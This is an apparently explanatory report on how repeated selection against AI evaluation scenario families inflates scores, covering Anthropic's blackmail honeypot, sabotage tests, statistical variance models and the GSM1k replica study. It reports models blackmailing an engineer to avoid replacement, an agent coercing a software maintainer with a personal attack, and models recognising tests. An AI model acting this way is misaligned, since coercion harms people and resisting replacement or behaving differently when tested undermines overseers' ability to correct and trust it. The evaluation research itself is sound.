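# Do fresh test items remove overfitting to the scenario family behind an AI test?

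## Items, scenario families and repeated testing

An evaluation of an AI model consists of a set of questions or staged situations and a rule for scoring the model's responses. Developers run evaluations while they build a model and again before they release it, and researchers use shared evaluations, known as benchmarks, to compare models from different companies. The same evaluation is often used on several models in a row. Because language models learn from internet text, the questions of a popular test can end up in the training data of the next model tested, sometimes with the answers. A common remedy is to write or generate new questions.

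New questions counter memorised answers, but they may do less against a slower effect of repeated testing. If a developer spends two years adjusting its models to do well on one kind of test, the models may also do well on new questions of that kind, whoever writes them. It is far from clear how well those results would predict the models' behaviour elsewhere.

### The blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic described a blackmail test in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report it published alongside the model. The researchers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. These implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. In the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts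 work, the researchers also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the successor as more capable and sharing its values, and even more often when they implied different values. The scenario's design explains much of this. The model strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, so the researchers left it only blackmail or acceptance. A staged situation like this, which gives a model an opportunity to misbehave, is called a honeypot evaluation.

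A month later Anthropic published results for 16 models from several companies. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The 96% for Claude Opus 4 need not conflict with the earlier 84%, which came from one version of the emails, because the rate had already changed with the wording. Anthropic's researchers cautioned that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas real deployments typically offer other options.

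Anthropic ultimately wants to know how an AI agent behaves when it handles real people's mail and its goals conflict with their decisions. This is the target behaviour, the ability or disposition in real use that a test is meant to measure. The blackmail test measured it imperfectly even on its first run, before anyone had trained or selected a model against the test.

### From one item to a whole genre

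An item is one concrete test question or scenario, with the exact wording and names the model receives. In one item from the blackmail test, the agent has the goal of serving American interests, an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it, and the emails contain evidence of Kyle's affair.

A template is a fixed text or plot with slots, from which a computer can produce thousands of items. Anthropic's scenario would become a template if the plot and wording were kept and the company, the engineer, the agent and its goal were left blank. A scenario family is broader and includes every item with the same task structure or plot, whether it came from a template or was written separately. For example, a writer who had never read Anthropic's emails could set the story in a hospital, with a scheduling agent due for removal and an administrator who has forged a diploma. This version would belong to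 the family even if it didn't share a sentence with the original.

A genre is a broader group of scenario families that resemble one another. School word problems are one genre, and ethical dilemmas staged for an AI agent are another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) averaged results over three honeypot families from this second genre: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) added new plots. In one, an agent at an AI laboratory has objected to an experiment and could tamper with it. In another, an agent on a founder's laptop is helping him wind up his company and finds a payment he would rather hide from investors. Neither plot is about blackmail, but a reader who knows the 2025 test will recognise the genre.

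A cue is any feature that marks an input as a test, whatever scenario family the input belongs to. When Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic remarked on artificial elements in the tests, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co." The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on work at the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment around it. A very high-stakes assignment may look like a test because models rarely get such work. If models met the same assignments in deployment, they would presumably be just as suspicious there, and the test would remain a fair sample. Odd file names and toy companies are a bigger problem because they don't appear in real use. Both the task and its environment can contribute to evaluation awareness,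 which is a model's ability to tell, or tendency to say, that it is being tested.

If a tester changes only the names, a model that had memorized the old transcript could no longer recite it, but every step of the reasoning would carry over, so the rate of blackmail would probably stay roughly the same. However, names can themselves affect behavior. In a research-sabotage honeypot, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model then drifts away from the character its safety training had shaped.

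Changing the plot makes the test harder for the model. A narrow habit of leaving engineers' affairs alone wouldn't help it decide whether to tamper with a colleague's training run. Only a more general disposition would help in both cases. The largest change is to a situation that no longer looks staged. Lynch and colleagues point to the MJ Rathbun incident, in which a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an autonomous agent's code contribution. The agent then published a personal attack on him to coerce him into reversing the decision. No researcher had limited the agent to two choices. One incident doesn't establish a rate, but a blackmail score ought to help predict events of this kind.

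### How test results shape a model that never saw the test

The familiar way for a test to lose its value is leakage, where test material enters the training data. For example, an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a version saved partway through training) sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from a published safety study, probably because transcripts of that study had got into its training data. Developers can search for such overlap. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test instances from 12 groups of benchmarks, using exact text matches, near-duplicates and similarity of meaning.

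A search of that kind finds nothing when the information travels through the developer's decisions. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, describes the three mechanisms of shared data rows, near-duplicate examples, and repeated querying of the same holdout, a set of questions kept out of training. Repeated querying bypasses the training data. The developer learns a little from each query about which variant scores better, and acts on it. Selection here means any use of test results to decide which checkpoint, data mix, training method or model to keep. It works through at least five routes.

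Test results affect the final model most directly through the choice of checkpoint. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 continuously during fine-tuning, the later phase of training that shapes a model's behaviour, and intervened in several rounds when a snapshot did badly. This is responsible practice, but it means that Anthropic arrived at the final model partly by comparing snapshots on those tests.

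Choosing the data mix has a similar effect earlier on. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes how researchers usually devise a filter for web text, train models on the result, measure benchmark scores and refine the filter. This cycle implicitly selects data that suits the benchmarks. The study did so explicitly, ranking web documents by their similarity to benchmark training examples. The researchers used only the benchmarks' training sets and screened one of their two web collections for text that overlapped with the test questions. Across more than 500 models, the method matched a strong existing filter with a little under half the computing power. Much of this gain may be real learning, since training on more science text should teach a model more science. But models trained on data matched to the standard benchmarks did best on those tasks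 at a cost to broader capabilities, while models trained on data matched to 39 other, more diverse benchmarks stayed competitive on the standard ones.

A developer can also collect or generate training data that resembles the test. After the Claude 4 results, Kutasov and colleagues had a model write tens of thousands of scenarios "similar in structure to our honeypot evaluations" and trained experimental models on them. Such data can bring the scenario family into training even if it contains no test items. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that improve with experience on business tasks, warns that improvement "may reflect template reuse" if the training tasks directly demonstrate the test procedure. The benchmark instead spreads the rules across the training tasks and recombines them in the test.

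Release decisions select among whole models. Based on its assessments, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safety standard and Claude Sonnet 4 under the less demanding ASL-2. Apollo Research had advised against deploying an early snapshot of Opus 4, even inside the company. Anthropic did not have results from the same tests on the final model, but judged from similar scenarios that its behaviour was now roughly in line with other deployed models. How far good results on similar scenarios can support such a judgement is a practical version of this report's question.

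The slowest route is inheritance, in which methods pass from one generation (a round of building, testing and keeping a model) to the next. Kutasov and colleagues compared many variants of training data by their honeypot scores and applied the resulting techniques to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. Test results also influenced which model drafted some of the new training data. They used Claude Sonnet 4 because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to misbehave in scenarios like the blackmail test.

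The same work shows how easily two meanings of "held out" are confused. Kutasov and colleagues call the blackmail evaluation held out because it lay outside most of their training distribution. Their experimental models had also finished pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have memorised it. In a stricter sense, a held-out family is one that has influenced neither training nor selection. The blackmail family no longer meets that definition because its scores helped decide which methods to keep.

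Test designers adapt to models too. Lynch and colleagues found their sabotage scenario by iterating mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that a low sabotage rate in another model may only mean they had not found the version of the scenario most likely to elicit sabotage from that model.

### Two claims about a fresh item

Fresh items are items that no model or developer has seen, drawn from an existing family. Regeneration means replacing used items with fresh ones from the same template or family. A model cannot have memorised the answers to fresh items, almost by definition.

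The second claim is that the score predicts the target behaviour, and fresh items alone do not establish it. Psychologists discuss this as construct validity, the degree to which a score supports conclusions about what the test claims to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, notes that a benchmark can give consistent scores while missing much of its target. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give an example from mathematics. AIME, an American competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and performance on them would not predict performance on larger numbers. Fresh problems written under the same rule would have the same limitation.

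Suppose a developer has used one scenario family to choose among checkpoints, data and methods, and then draws fresh items from that family. Does the new score predict the target behaviour as well as a score from the family did before any selection?

One view is that generating new items restores a test's validity, because the damage comes from reusing particular questions. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that measures how often one behaviour occurs across automatically generated scenarios, and Anthropic has argued that the field needs faster, more scalable ways to generate evaluations for misaligned behaviour. The opposing view is that new items hide the overfitting. If the developer's choices have favoured models that handle the plot well, every new item with that plot will show the same advantage, and the score will seem more trustworthy than it is because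 the items are new. Kutasov and colleagues make the related argument that training on scenarios close to the test makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

One passage in Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks gives some support to both answers. They write that when a benchmark is widely used, researchers gradually favour techniques suited to it, and that this selection of methods can lead to overfitting much as repeated use of a validation set does. The proposed remedies they mention include procedurally generated tasks, which keep a benchmark up to date. Whether such tasks remove the overfitting depends on whether it is at the level of the items or the family. Item-level overfitting is a score advantage that disappears when fresh items replace the old ones, while family-level overfitting is an advantage that persists on fresh items but disappears in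 a new family or in real use. A sharp drop on fresh items of equal difficulty would point to item-level overfitting. An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because the model may have really improved or may have only learned the family.

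## What selection picks up at each level

When a score does not drop on fresh items, it may reflect general improvement, learning specific to the scenario family, or both. The likely mix depends on which test the developer used for selection, and a small statistical model gives a rough estimate of it.

### Three parts of a score

Suppose a developer gives ten candidates, such as model checkpoints, the same test and keeps the one with the highest score, where a higher score means better behavior. Only differences between candidates affect the choice, so we can measure every score relative to an average candidate's.

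A candidate's score on one item is then the sum of three components. The target component T is the candidate's advantage across all the situations the test is supposed to represent. The family component F is its extra advantage in this plot. For example, a model may be mediocre in general but unusually careful about blackmail. The item component I is everything else, including the model's reaction to the item's wording and names, and the randomness of a single run.

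If the test has k families with m items in each, the mean score averages over k family components and km item components. Averaging n independent quantities divides their variance by n, so the variance of the candidates' mean scores is

var(T) + var(F)/k + var(I)/(km)

The formula doesn't divide var(T), because a candidate's T is the same for every item. It assumes that the components are independent, and the calculations below also assume that they are normally distributed. Both assumptions are convenient but not obviously true.

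This is a simplified version of generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues developed in 1972 to estimate how much a measurement depends on how it was taken. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies the theory to AI systems whose answers are graded by other language models. Some systems do better with some judges, and only adding judges, not items, reduces the resulting error. Scenario families affect scores in the same way here, so adding items within the same families does not reduce the error they cause.

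The same problem comes up when researchers put error bars on test scores. Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for these benchmarks, which allow for correlation within a group. If the scores in a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as one observation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that this correction fails on small tests, and proposes a model in which each group has its own success rate that varies around the overall rate. Neither method helps a developer whose test has only one family, because there is no spread between groups to measure and T and F appear only as a sum.

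### Choosing the best of ten

If var(T) = 1, var(F) = 1 and var(I) = 10, the mean score over 20 items from one family has a variance of 1 + 1 + 10/20 = 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.58. The three assumed variances are illustrative, but it seems reasonable that single items are much noisier than the other two components. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.43 higher than the average candidate.

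If the components are independent and normal, each is expected to contribute to that lead in proportion to its share of the variance. T and F each account for 40% of the variance and I for 20%, so T and F are each expected to contribute 0.97 of the 2.43 lead, and I 0.49.

If the developer now draws 20 fresh items from the same family, the winner's lead drops by 0.49, or a fifth. In a new family, the lead would fall to 0.97. The first drop can therefore look as if the developer has removed the overfitting when some remains.

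The split changes with the shape of the test:

| Test used for selection | Winner's lead | From T | From F | From I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 family, 20 items | 2.43 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 1 family, 1,000 items | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.01 |
| 10 families, 2 items each | 1.95 | 1.22 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| 10 families, 20 items each | 1.65 | 1.44 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

With 1,000 items in one family, fresh items remove only about 0.01 of the lead. The test therefore appears almost free of overfitting, yet half of the winner's advantage is specific to the family. Adding items makes the selection more precise, but it still selects for the sum of T and F. Even with unlimited items, the winner's expected T stays at 1.09, compared with 1.54 when selecting on a perfect measure of the target.

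Spreading items over more families reduces the family component's influence on the score. The test in the third row has 20 items, like the first, but spreads them over ten families. It selects a candidate with a higher T, even though each family gets only two items. It also shows the largest drop on fresh items, nearly a third of the lead. A developer who judged these tests by how well scores held up on fresh items would prefer the single family with 1,000 items, although that test is worse at selecting for the target.

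When items are plentiful and F varies as much as T, the family-specific share of the lead is 1/(k + 1). That is a half for one family and a quarter for three, the number of honeypot families that Kutasov and colleagues averaged over. Some newer tests are much broader. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 35 workplace scenarios in which an agent meets a threat to its goals and an opportunity to misbehave, with 25 responses collected to each from ten models. The 25 responses count as one item here, because the wording stays the same and repetition averages out only the randomness of single runs. The 35 scenarios may also amount to fewer than 35 families, because they combine five kinds of threat with seven industries, and a model that has learned how to respond to a threatened shutdown in a hospital may do equally well in a bank.

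### Five generations of selection

Selecting once among ten candidates gives the winner a modest advantage specific to the scenario family. This advantage grows when each winner becomes the starting point for the next generation.

Suppose the developer makes ten variants of each winner, and each variant's T and F differ from the parent's by new independent amounts, again with variance 1. Every generation is tested on the same family with 20 fresh items. The item component gained in one round doesn't carry over to the next, because the items have changed, but the variants inherit T and F. After five generations, the model has gained 4.87 in each of T and F, so it leads the original average candidate by 9.74 on fresh items from that family and by 4.87 in any other family.

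The check with fresh items becomes more reassuring with each generation. It shows the same drop of 0.49 every time, which is 20% of the total lead in the first generation but only about 5% by the fifth.

If the developer also replaces the family each time, T still rises by 0.97 per generation, because a single unfamiliar family distorts selection as much as a familiar one. But the F gained in earlier rounds no longer counts, so the lead on a sixth family would be 4.87, all of it from T. Replacing the family keeps earlier gains in F from inflating the score, but it doesn't improve selection. To do that, the developer would need several families in each round. With ten families of 20 items, T would reach 7.18 after five generations.

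New plots work this well only if they share nothing with the old ones except the target behaviour. Suppose half of the family variance belongs to the genre, so a model that handles one staged dilemma well tends to handle others well too. Each generation then adds 0.97 to T and 0.49 to the genre component, which remains when the plot changes. After five generations, a new family from the genre would show a lead of 7.30, a third of which would disappear outside the genre. Using ten families per round would not reduce that share if all ten came from the same genre. A shared cue has the same effect. If every family is set in a company with an implausible name, a tendency to behave well around such companies accumulates however often the testers change the story.

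In real development, a new model may inherit only part of its predecessor's habits, and scores have a ceiling. Zhang and colleagues found near-zero rates of misbehaviour for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all their conditions. A developer choosing among variants of such a model would have almost no differences to select on, so accumulation would stall at every level, and the model would keep whatever F it had already picked up.

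Eicher (2026) simulated a related process in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each simulated model is a collection of abstract "beliefs". Each belief has a test signal, which affects the model's score, and a true value, which represents its effect on the world. Models with higher scores leave more copies in the next generation.

In the simplest version, Eicher varied the correlation between test signal and true value. Final test scores stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43, while the average true value rose from −0.03 at a correlation of zero to 0.40 at a correlation of one. At a correlation of zero, deceptive beliefs, which look good on the test but do harm, made up 35% of the final population, compared with the 25% expected by chance at the start. In the variance model, the corresponding correlation between mean score and T is 0.63 for one family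 with 20 items, 0.71 for one family with 1,000 items, and 0.93 for ten families with 20 items each.

When Eicher drew the beliefs from three clusters, 10% came from a deceptive cluster, but deceptive beliefs made up 32% of the final population. Eicher finds this troubling, though some of the rise may come from the definitions, because beliefs from the other clusters also count as deceptive if their value is negative. Allowing random changes between generations raised the test score under strong selection from 0.70 to 0.96. With these changes, the average true value was slightly lower under strong selection than under weak selection.

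The most elaborate version let the evaluator replace questions over time, aiming the new ones at deceptive beliefs that had become common. New questions alone lowered the average true value by 0.06. Improving the correlation over time reduced the share of deceptive beliefs but also lowered test scores. Only the combination of new questions, a better correlation and random changes raised the true value. It rose by 0.12, with no significant drop in test scores. Eicher did not try the measures in pairs, so it is unclear how much the new questions contributed. The simulation has no scenario families or real models, so it shows only what follows from its assumptions and is not evidence about any actual developer. Still, like the variance model, it suggests that new questions do little for a test that tracks the target poorly.

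### What a reusable test set guarantees

Statisticians have long studied the reuse of test sets. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) starts from the observation that a holdout set gives a valid estimate only if the analyst's choices do not depend on it. The paper cites a demonstration by Freedman, who selected the variables that seemed to predict an outcome and then fitted a regression to the same data. The regression looked impressive even though the variables had no relationship to the outcome.

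Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, gives the analyst only indirect access to the holdout. The analyst can use the training set freely and submits questions, such as how accurate a given predictor is. For each question, Thresholdout computes the average on both sets. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the sets agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout average with some noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. With suitable settings, all the answers are probably close to the truth, even if each question depends on earlier answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that few of them overfit the training set.

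Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a similar safeguard for public competitions. Their leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so participants cannot exploit small fluctuations. For k submissions and n test examples, its error is at most on the order of the cube root of log(k)/n, whereas the usual leaderboard's error can grow with the square root of k. The two leaderboards gave very similar results on real submissions from one Kaggle competition, because little overfitting had occurred there. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) later found that the protection weakens if a participant holds many accounts. The number of test examples the leaderboard needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

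In both cases, "the truth" means the average over the distribution the test examples came from. If the holdout was generated from a blackmail template, the theorems guarantee an accurate estimate of how the model behaves on that template. The guarantee does not extend to hospital schedulers or real inboxes. In terms of the variance model, the theorems protect against the item component but do not separate T from F.

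*BAITBENCH* deliberately includes an example of such a component. In one of its tasks, an agent must predict a number for samples that belong to various entities, such as users or devices. The number is the sum of a learnable signal, a fixed offset for each entity, and noise. Because the same entities appear in the training data and the public test, an agent can estimate an entity's offset by averaging its training values. This works on test rows the agent has never seen, and it would work on any number of further rows from the same entities. The trick would therefore also be accurate on a holdout drawn from those entities, but its advantage disappears when the entities are new.

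The theory also suggests that selection alone causes little item-level overfitting on a large test. Dwork and colleagues show that a short record of earlier results limits how much an analyst can overfit. Suppose a developer never replaces its 1,000 items and learns only which of ten candidates won in each of five generations. There are about 111,000 candidates it could end up testing. A standard inequality bounds the probability that a given candidate's average on the 1,000 items differs from its average on the whole family by more than 10 percentage points. Summing these bounds over all the candidates gives a probability below 0.05% that any of them differs by that much. This developer would gain almost nothing from regenerating the items. Regeneration is worth more when test items leak into the training data, or when developers read the transcripts and learn far more than which candidate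 won.

### How far the assumptions hold

The worked example gives F the same variance as T. Several studies have measured something similar, though none of them measured exactly this.

Generalizability theory summarises such measurements in a coefficient, the share of the variance in scores that would carry over to other versions of the test. In the worked example it is 0.40 for one family with 20 items, 0.50 for one family with 1,000 items and 0.87 for ten families with 20 items each. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without software that splits up or coordinates a model's work. Gringras used five of the models to estimate the coefficient at 0.25, but with so few models the interval runs from 0 to 0.88. The projected coefficient for a design with 12 benchmarks and eight kinds of software is still only 0.51. The largest component,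 about 59% of the random variance, was the interaction between model and benchmark, meaning that different benchmarks favoured different models. The benchmarks cover separate properties, including bias and sycophancy, so part of this interaction is a real difference in behaviour, which does not count as overfitting under the variance model.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) provides the clearest case of items failing to help. Researchers have tried to read evaluation awareness from a model's internal activations by comparing prompts that announce a test with prompts that don't. Noël varied the wording of these prompts in 36 combinations across four small models. The coefficient for a single wording was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the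 model*, studied models' stated preferences about matters such as shutdown. The prompt format affected 87.6% of the variance distinguishing one model from another, and a reliable ranking of outcomes would need about 38 formats. Both studies concern fragile measurements of a model's inner states or attitudes, and there is no strong reason to expect the same ratios for behaviour in a blackmail scenario.

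Other results suggest a smaller problem. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of 12 voice-agent systems, the interaction between system and scenario accounts for only 4–18% of the variance in scores, although its scenarios are closer to items than to families. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) scored 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others, a pattern they compare to the general factor in human intelligence tests. If there is such a factor, T may be large, and selection on almost any family would mostly favour better models. However, self-preservation was an exception, since models that scored higher on it tended to have lower general alignment. This may matter for the blackmail test, which threatens the model with replacement. The 904 scenarios also share a genre and a judge, Claude Opus 4.5,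 so the general factor could include skill at staged dilemmas as well as good behaviour outside them.

These studies all compare different models, most of them from different companies, but a developer often chooses among closely related ones. Checkpoints from one training run may hardly differ in F. If var(F) were 0.1 instead of 1, selection with one family of 20 items would pick up 0.12 of F and 0.61 of I, and fresh items would remove most of the overfitting. Candidates trained on different data could differ much more in F, especially if some of the data resembled the test. There is therefore more reason to worry about families when choosing data and methods than when choosing among neighbouring checkpoints.

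T and F may also be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the winner in the first example would gain 1.24 in T instead of 0.97, since candidates that handle the plot well would also tend to be better in general. With a correlation of −0.5, it would gain only 0.63. A negative correlation could arise if some training methods teach the plot while weakening broader judgement.

Selection is also fairly weak. Picking one of ten candidates conveys at most 3.3 bits of information, and the benefit of adding candidates shrinks quickly. The best of 100 is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, less than twice as far as the best of ten. Training directly on a test can push a model much further. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and a test passes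 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains against the test, and models can easily learn to circumvent it, the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%. If the developer instead discards every model that fails and tries another idea, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

A commenter objected that the ideas would probably not succeed or fail independently, because alignment may be easy or hard for all of them. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, questions whether the two uses are so separate, since ordinary training objectives already contain many things that correlate with alignment. The distinction still seems right for a single round with independent ideas, but it becomes less clear when developers use past scores to decide what to try next, as the original post acknowledges.

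In the same example, if a second test's errors were independent of the first's, a model that passed both would have a 90% chance of being aligned. But suppose the second test uses fresh items from the same scenario family, and the misaligned models passed the first test because they handle that plot well. They would all pass again, and the chance would still be 50%.

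## New questions written to match an old test

A researcher who suspects that a public test has lost its value can write a replica and give both tests to the same models. A replica has new items but matches the original's task, format and difficulty as closely as possible. In the variance model, a model's scores on the two tests contain the same target component T and family component F, so subtracting one score from the other cancels them. The remaining gap is the model's advantage on the old items, plus any difference in difficulty between the two sets and sampling noise.

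### Replicas of two image tests

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) applied this method to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost a decade. They collected 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, following the original labelling instructions. Every classifier was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

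Later models lost less accuracy on the new images than earlier ones did. If years of tuning had fitted the classifiers to the old images, later models should have lost more, because they came out of more rounds of tuning. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, a much older approach fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Percentage points exaggerate the contrast because scores bunch up near 100%. When each accuracy is converted to a position on a normal curve to correct for this, the seven CIFAR-10 models in the paper's summary all fall by nearly the same amount, between 0.42 and 0.47 standard deviations. A set of slightly harder images would produce this pattern.

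For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues traced much of the difficulty to how people had chosen the images. Online workers had selected the photographs that showed a given object, so the researchers repeated this step and recorded how many workers selected each photograph. When they matched the original test's selection rates, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points. When they used the photographs that workers selected most often, it rose by 2.1 points. The labels were correct in both sets. This choice of photographs changed scores by about as much as the spread across nearly all the neural networks in the study.

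The researchers concluded that a shift in difficulty was the likelier cause, but they left open the possibility that reuse of the test might have inflated every model's score by a similar amount, which would not change the ranking. To rule this out, they would have needed images from the original draw that someone had kept hidden for years, and they knew of none.

### How Scale AI built GSM1k

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In one of them, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the solver must work out how many pages he writes in a year. Solving the problems takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By June 2024 the best models scored over 95%, and many researchers suspected that some models had seen the test questions in training.

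Scale AI, a company that supplies training and test data, therefore commissioned a replica of GSM8K called GSM1k, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). Writers saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps and wrote a new problem that took the same number. They were not allowed to paraphrase the examples or use a chatbot. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a final audit. The new problems still tended to have slightly larger answers than the old ones, and language models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the team removed another 170 to match the answer sizes, leaving 1,205. The project paid annotators about $180,000.

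People could barely tell GSM1k problems from GSM8K problems. Nineteen annotators who had not written any of the problems tried to pick out one GSM1k problem mixed with four from GSM8K. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Guessing alone would produce a result at least this high about 6% of the time.

The evidence on difficulty is weaker. In a timed trial, 14 annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. But they solved only about 60 problems of each kind in total, too few to detect a modest difference. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which had trained only on data from before GSM8K existed, and found little difference between the two sets. This is also weak evidence, because the largest version of GPT-2 solved fewer than 1% of the problems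 in each set.

### Which models scored lower

Zhang and colleagues gave both tests to more than 60 models. The standard prompt included five worked examples from GSM8K's training set before each question. An alternative prompt used examples from elsewhere. The table shows results for ten of the models. The researchers calculated the changes, given in percentage points, before rounding the scores.

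| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change | Change with alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | −6.3 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 | −2.3 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | −3.5 | −1.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | −0.5 | −3.5 |
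| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.7% | 21.7% | +3.1 | −6.4 |

The largest drop was 8 points, though an earlier version of the paper put it at 13. Microsoft's Phi models and the smaller Mistral models did worse on GSM1k at almost every size and version, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both tests.

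The gap for any single model is not very reliable. At an accuracy of around 80%, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 3 points in either direction between tests of this size. The prompt also affects the gap. With the alternative prompt instead of the standard one, DeepSeek-Math's score on GSM8K rose from 18.7% to 76.0%, and its result went from a small gain on GSM1k relative to GSM8K to one of the largest drops. The automatic scoring marks a correct answer as wrong if it isn't in the expected format, which probably explains the low scores. For Scale AI's public leaderboard, *Math*, people extracted the answers by hand, and Claude 3 Opus scored 95.2% on GSM1k, compared with 82.4% in the paper. This 13-point difference from formatting is larger than any of the gaps the study was designed to measure. But Zhang and colleagues also checked a subset of models by hand and found no major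 change in their conclusions, and the same model families tended to show drops with both prompts.

### Memorised questions and similar training data

If memorisation caused the drops, the models with the largest drops should also assign unusually high probabilities to the text of GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test set, adjusting for its length. Models that assigned higher probabilities did tend to have larger drops.

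The paper is inconsistent about the strength of this relationship. The abstract gives Spearman's r² as 0.36, which implies a correlation of 0.6 between the models' ranks on the two measures. A passage in the main text gives 0.36 as the correlation itself, with a p-value of 0.03, which would make r² only 0.13. The p-value fits the lower correlation better, since a correlation of 0.6 across a few dozen models would produce a much smaller p-value.

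Even on the stronger reading, most of the variation remains unexplained, and some models don't fit the pattern. Mixtral-8x22B assigned GSM8K the lowest probability and its further-trained Instruct version assigned it the highest, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. The Llemma models, built for mathematics, also assigned GSM8K high probability, but their scores dropped little. Their developers had published the training data and reported that it contained very few GSM8K problems, so a few leaked problems do not necessarily inflate a score.

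Math-Shepherd, by contrast, had one of the largest drops even though it did not assign especially high probability to the text of GSM8K. Its developers had trained it with a reward model, a second model that grades the steps of a solution. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model passed on information about correct solutions to GSM8K problems, even if the problems themselves were never in the training data.

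They also suggest that some developers collected training data similar to GSM8K or selected final checkpoints by their GSM8K scores. Checkpoint selection alone could explain a drop of a point or two, but probably not the largest drops, such as Math-Shepherd's 7 points. Suppose a developer uses GSM8K's 1,319 test questions to pick the best of ten equally good checkpoints. At an accuracy near 80%, the winner's score would exceed its true accuracy by about 1.7 points on average. The difference would be smaller if the checkpoints made the same mistakes, as neighbouring checkpoints usually do.

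Training on similar data could have a larger effect, but the comparison would detect only the gains specific to the old questions. Paraphrases of particular GSM8K questions would mainly raise the GSM8K score. Thousands of original word problems in the same style would probably raise both scores about equally, so a model could have gained a lot from them without scoring lower on the new test.

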